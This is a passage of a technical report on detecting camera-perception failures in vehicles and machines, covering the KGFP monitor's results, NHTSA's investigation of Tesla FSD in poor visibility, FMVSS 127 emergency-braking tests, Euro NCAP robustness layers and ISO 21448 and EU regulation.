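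The threshold was set so that 5% of the safe pictures in a separate validation set caused a false alarm. For the pictures each monitor accepted, the table shows the share of people that YOLOv8l found. "Unfamiliarity test" is the method based on the fifth-nearest example.

| Test images | No monitor | Unfamiliarity test | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (COCO) | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
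| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, KGFP lowered the miss rate in accepted pictures from 35.7% to 15.5%, while the unfamiliarity test barely changed it. The comparison favours KGFP, because it learned from examples of failure and the other monitor saw only safe pictures. With a network trained on the same failure labels but given only DINO's description, the detector found 69.1% of objects in accepted pictures, compared with 84.5% for KGFP. A version that kept both descriptions but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the detector's features with DINO's, and the angle added less than a percentage point.

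The monitor was much less useful in bad weather, where the miss rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. Across all six unfamiliar kinds of picture, YOLOv8l still missed nearly two thirds of the people in the pictures that KGFP accepted, so KGFP often failed to give the expected default warning. (The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, but its results contradict this.) KGFP ranked pictures fairly well. In pairs of one safe and one unsafe picture, it rated the unsafe one as riskier 92.9% of the time on COCO and 80.3% of the time on the unfamiliar kinds, so part of the problem is probably the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary photographs. Resetting it would require labelled pictures from the new conditions.

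KGFP raises recall by setting some pictures aside, not by finding the missed people, and the 84.5% doesn't show how many pictures it sets aside. The 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a moving vehicle. At ten pictures a second, it means an average of one false alarm every two seconds when the detector has missed no one. Requiring several warnings in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay real warnings, and consecutive pictures that are nearly identical tend to produce the same false alarm.

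DINO adds its own delay, which the researchers haven't measured. They suggest checking only some frames. If the monitor checked every tenth frame at 30 frames a second, a warning could come a third of a second later, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres. They also acknowledge that one label for the whole picture may be too coarse, since missing someone far away counts as much as missing someone directly ahead. None of the test sets isolates darkness, glare or sensor noise, so it is unknown how well KGFP would work on a dark road.

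### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

The mildest response to a warning is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance at which its detector still works. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, a car that detects obstacles at 100 metres can travel at up to 130 km/h on a dry road. If glare cuts the detection distance to 25 metres, the limit falls to 59 km/h. To choose its speed, the car would need an estimate of this distance, not just a "safe" or "unsafe" signal. Sudden slowing also increases the risk that another vehicle will hit the car from behind.

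For a saw or a slow robot, stopping at once is usually the safest response. A car that stops in a motorway lane is a danger, and to reach the hard shoulder it must still be able to detect the shoulder and any traffic in the way. A surveillance system can alert an operator to the entrance its cameras no longer cover.

Driver-assistance systems usually hand control back to the driver. This works only if the driver is ready to take over, and the fog or low sun that impairs the cameras may also impair the driver's view. In correspondence about Tesla's system, NHTSA objected to a function that it feared would encourage drowsy drivers to switch on automated driving. Drowsy drivers are less able to take over when the cameras fail.

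### Four seconds or one

Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle hidden in a dust cloud. The driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the warning and start braking, and the car then slows at 8 m/s². If the car brakes by itself, the delay is half a second. The table shows the speed at impact.

| Warning before impact (at 100 km/h) | Driver brakes | Car brakes by itself |
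|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 100 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 84 km/h | Stops in time |
| 4 seconds | 37 km/h | Stops in time |
| 5 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The driver needs about 4.2 seconds of warning to avoid the crash, and a warning in the last 2.5 seconds doesn't help. Drivers' reaction times vary, but the monitor has to react to the dust, because a warning that waits until the camera detects the hidden vehicle would come too late.

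A monitor that warns earlier usually has to be more sensitive, so it also reacts to patches of glare that would have passed harmlessly. Drivers who have dismissed several of these false warnings may ignore a real one.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US is investigating late warnings from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and delivered it to new and existing cars as a software update.

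On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after cars with FSD engaged entered areas of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. NHTSA wanted to know how FSD detects and responds to poor visibility, whether similar crashes had happened, and what changes Tesla had made to the system.

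On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both the detector and the monitor had failed.

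These findings are preliminary, and NHTSA hasn't concluded that FSD has a safety defect. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still uses the term "alleged defect" for the failure to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver in time. It says the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" of the conditions or of their responsibility to intervene, which is an inference from the crash reports.

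Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles also don't give a crash rate, because nobody has published how far FSD drives in glare, fog or dust. The true number of crashes may be higher, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. The crash files are a biased sample for judging the monitor, because they normally exclude incidents where a warning came early enough for the driver to avoid a crash.

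### An update that might have affected three crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. Given the dates, the crash may have prompted the update, but NHTSA doesn't say so.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. The update might not have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to react. Tesla's conclusion also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. The analysis is not public.

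In its second summary of 18 March 2026, which opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about both the original and the updated system. At that time, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

Tesla has also described a way to improve the picture itself. NHTSA reports that the company announced a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" on an earnings call in April 2025 and said that it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Tesla hasn't published a technical description, but the term may mean that FSD's neural network reads RAW data instead of processed images. That could preserve faint differences in bright areas, but it couldn't restore saturated pixels or remove the shot noise from stray light. Unless the cameras also changed, Tesla's claim to eliminate the degradation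 is therefore too strong.

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's information request of 2 July 2026 has 24 parts, several of them about timing. The agency wants to know how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how soon an alert follows, how long FSD then stays engaged, and whether the car brakes or steers before FSD disengages. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, even if FSD handed over control a second before impact.

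NHTSA also asks how often Tesla's visibility monitors are right and wrong, including how many times they missed poor visibility or raised false alarms. Those figures would show far more about the monitors than the nine crashes can. A related question is whether changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility also caused the system to miss more real hazards.

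NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requests any tests of how the change affected drivers. A silent yellow alert is probably easier to overlook, though it may also annoy drivers less when the warning is unnecessary. NHTSA also asks whether certain public statements imply more capability than FSD has, including Tesla's statement that it "can drive in whiteout conditions".

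In its fourth request, NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla gave the agency during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection.

The document isn't public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it "almost certainly" shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but that is a guess based on the document's title. The article also quotes private messages in which Musk accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras. Even if the document shows that radar would have helped in some cases, it may not cover the conditions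 in the nine crashes.

NHTSA also limits the investigation to poor visibility that the car can't clear for itself, and notes that headlights may deal with ordinary darkness and wipers with ordinary rain. The investigation therefore may not show whether FSD recognises when a road is too dark for its cameras.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a public reply from Tesla, a recall or a decision to close the case.

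Much of the evidence may stay confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one earlier response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. In *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep its data on 22 incidents secret, and it made the same request for its data on eight incidents in a letter of the same title (2026). The later letter argues that the data would show competitors how Tesla's software works and how the company investigates incidents.

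## What do safety standards and laws require?

US law does not yet require new cars to have automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will require it from 1 September 2029, unless NHTSA moves the date. The standard covers cars, vans and pickups weighing up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds) fully loaded. When NHTSA issued the standard in 2024, it expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to Claims Journal's *US to Require New Cars to Have Emergency Braking Systems by 2029* (2024).

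### Stopping for a dummy in the dark

The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, available in full online at eCFR, requires a car to warn the driver and then avoid the dummy completely in each pedestrian test. The car drives towards the dummy on a straight, dry track, and the test driver doesn't brake. In the dark tests, ambient light may not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Testers run the dark tests with low beams and separately with high beams.

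| Pedestrian dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the right, to the middle of the car's path | 10–60 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walking from the right, to the near quarter of the car's width | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult running from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
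| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |

These speeds are demanding because a car at 60 km/h must detect the dummy at least 26 metres away, assuming the same half-second delay and hard braking as earlier. In the IIHS tests of 2018 to 2023 models, the average system could brake in time at night on low beams only below 49 km/h. NHTSA can also test at any speed in the range, so a carmaker can't tune the system for one known speed.

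The standard has two tests for false braking, both run in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two stationary vehicles. A carmaker could therefore lower its detector's confidence threshold at night to pass the tests in the dark, and no test would reveal the extra false alarms.

The tests exclude several conditions that impair cameras. Testers may not drive in rain, fog or smoke, and the sensors must be clean. Testers also may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction. This makes results easier to repeat, but it excludes the low sun that blinds a camera most severely.

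The standard requires a car to check continuously for malfunctions, including reduced performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to turn on a warning light if automatic emergency braking (AEB) can no longer meet the requirements. Carmakers objected that this was too vague. NHTSA (2024) replied that a system doesn't have to recognise every condition that could impair it, and that manufacturers are best placed to decide what counts as a malfunction in their own designs. It added that compliance tests of warning lights typically create an obvious fault, for example by disconnecting the power. A car could pass such a test and still fail to detect a thin film of dirt on a sensor.

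### A child between parked cars

For the obstructed test, testers park two dummy vehicles in a row on the right, 1 metre apart. A child dummy moves out 1 metre beyond the farther vehicle at 5 km/h and would reach the middle of the approaching car's path as the car arrived.

The first version of this test placed the parked vehicles too close to the test car's path. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, calculated that a car 1.57 metres wide would have 0.35 seconds to recognise the child and start braking, or only 0.15 seconds in the least favourable positions the test permitted. NHTSA confirmed the problem in 2024 and moved the parked vehicles to at least 2.2 metres from the line the test car follows.

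The child now needs 1.58 seconds to walk from the edge of the parked vehicles to that line. Under the Alliance's assumptions about braking, a car at 50 km/h needs 13 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 0.93 seconds without braking. That leaves about 0.65 seconds for detection, a little more than the half-second delay assumed earlier. Moving the parked vehicles by a few tens of centimetres changed the test from nearly impossible to hard for a narrow car.

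### A proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until 1 September 2031, and small manufacturers until 2032, to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. This is a notice of proposed rulemaking, with 60 days for public comment after publication, so the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the change as if it had already happened.

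Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said that automatic emergency braking (AEB) technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and proposing a procedure for checking that cars detect malfunctions.

In 2024, the agency had called the 2029 deadline practicable, arguing that one tested car, priced below the market average, had met the requirements. It also argued that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology, and cited IIHS tests in which the share of cars that always avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. Those tests used a car as the target, so they provide little evidence about detecting pedestrians at night. The Alliance disputed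 that a single car's success proved anything about the whole fleet, and later asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety groups and insurers, opposes the delay. Its president, Cathy Chase, argues in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. However, a car with AEB can still hit a pedestrian on an unlit road, so the 90% figure is weaker support for her argument than it seems.

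NHTSA is probably right that many current cars would fail the dark tests, but that doesn't show that they would still fail in 2029. The four models in AAA's night tests improved considerably between 2019 and 2025, before any federal deadline applied, although AAA drove at only 40 km/h.

Consumer ratings could maintain some pressure in the meantime. NHTSA's own rating programme was due to add pedestrian AEB for 2026 models, but the agency postponed this by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

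### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP's star ratings are not law either, so a carmaker can sell a car that scores badly, though a poor rating may reduce sales. Until 2026, Euro NCAP relied largely on controlled track tests. Its 2026 protocol adds "robustness layers", which change the conditions of a standard test to check whether the car still performs adequately. Perez and colleagues describe how carmakers have to support their claims.

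| What changes | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Darkness, at 1 lux | Track test |
| Clutter, such as traffic signs or people standing nearby | Track test |
| The other road user's speed, position or direction | Track test |
| The driver's actions before the collision | Track test |
| The other road user's type, colour or shape | Data from public roads |
| Rain, fog, dirt, ice and humidity | Data from public roads |

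The protocol also covers glare from the sun and headlights. Perez and colleagues list only darkness and clutter as environmental conditions suitable for track testing, so carmakers probably use road data to demonstrate performance in glare too.

For the standard tests, the carmaker predicts how the car will perform at each combination of speed and point of impact, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection, which discourages optimistic predictions. Road data are harder to check this way because the carmaker can't arrange for a pedestrian to step out in front of a car in fog. Such data can show that autonomous emergency braking (AEB) stays switched on in fog and that the camera detects people on the pavement, but they will rarely show whether the car would have stopped for someone who stepped out.

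Another reason appearance is hard to test on a track is that dummies have standard shapes and reflective properties so that sensors recognise them as people. If a tester changes a dummy's clothes and the car hits it, the carmaker can object that its detector would have recognised a real person in the same clothes. The same objection applies to the experiment with reflective strips, and only tests with recordings of real people could settle the question.

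Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting their control software, without fitting better sensors. Their conclusion is plausible for small changes in another car's speed or position, which hardly affected the sensors they tested. It is less convincing for darkness, which severely affected their camera, and they didn't test rain, dirt or glare.

### When every component works

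A track test covers a few chosen situations, but ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, requires developers to search for dangerous situations themselves. It covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means safety from hazards that arise even though no component has failed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken circuit.

Suppose a car normally detects pedestrians at 60 metres. One evening, the sun is straight ahead, 8 degrees above the horizon, and stray light in the lens washes out the image. The detector doesn't find a pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away. As in the earlier example of the child, a car at 50 km/h can't stop in that distance, even though its camera, software and brakes all work as designed.

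Under ISO 21448, the low sun is a triggering condition, the camera's weakness in stray light is a functional insufficiency, and the late braking is the hazardous behaviour. The developer first estimates how serious the hazard is and how often it will arise. If the sun is in this position for one driving hour in 200, and a pedestrian steps out at close range once in 10,000 hours, the two coincide once in 2 million hours. For a million cars driven 300 hours a year each, that is 150 times a year. This assumes the two are independent, but low sun during the evening rush hour could make the true figure higher.

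The developer then reduces the risk, for example with a lens that scatters less light, a radar, or a monitor that slows the car in glare. Tests with low sun can confirm that the change works, but ISO 21448 also requires a search for hazards the developer has not yet identified, such as sunlight reflected from a glass building. Finally, the developer has to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. The standard sets no single figure for this criterion, so two companies can both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

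ISO/PAS 8800 applies this kind of safety reasoning to machine learning, including how developers choose and check training data and monitor a model in use. For the low-sun case, they would have to justify how many images with glare the training set contains. IEEE 2020 defines ways to measure the image quality of car cameras, including noise, dynamic range and flicker. A carmaker can use these measurements to compare two suppliers' cameras, but a good score doesn't show that a detector will find the pedestrian.

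The evidence a developer must provide also depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A driverless taxi service that stops before dark needs no evidence about unlit roads at night. Emergency braking in a private car cannot be limited in this way, because the owner will drive at night and in the rain. An ODD that excludes fog or glare protects people only if the car can recognise those conditions, which is the ability in question in the Tesla investigation.

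### Cameras that guard machines

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies to new machines, including saws and industrial robots, from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the control system must withstand the influences it is exposed to in operation. For a camera that stops a saw when a hand comes near, normal use includes sawdust, gloves and dim workshops, so the risk assessment must cover them. If the detector can't reliably detect hands in these conditions, the saw needs another safeguard, such as a physical guard.

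The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a detector whose weights are fixed after training. The answer also affects whether the detector is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which generally treats AI in a product's safety component as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment.

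Steckhan and colleagues consider camera-based hand detection to be high-risk under the EU AI Act. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, technical records, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would apply to safety components in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028, so the requirements may take effect well after those of the Machinery Regulation.

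Neither law sets a maximum miss rate for hands. Steckhan and colleagues suggest organising the evidence by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into people, activities, surroundings and sensors, listing the factors that could vary in each, and recording how the detector performs when each factor changes. An inspector can then see, for example, that the manufacturer tested gloves but not wet hands. The inspector still can't tell from these records what miss rate is acceptable.

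### What passing a test proves

Carmakers asked NHTSA to let a car pass if it avoided the dummy in, for example, five runs out of seven. The agency refused, so a single contact counts as a failure. Even so, a few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 12% chance of passing 20.

Passing FMVSS 127 also proves little about how a system handles combined difficulties. The standard includes tests with an adult in full view in the dark and a partly hidden child in daylight, but not a partly hidden child in the dark. NHTSA acknowledged in 2024 that its test conditions are idealised and that a standard can't efficiently test all the variation on real roads. It tried to allow for that variation when it estimated the rule's benefits.

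A detector that works in hard conditions can still fail in easier ones. Mechanical parts are often more predictable. For example, brakes that stop a car from 60 km/h will also stop it from 40. But in Kidd and Spivey's experiment, brighter street lighting or reflective clothing sometimes made a car slow less. A car that passes a test at 0.2 lux could therefore still hit a road worker under a street lamp.
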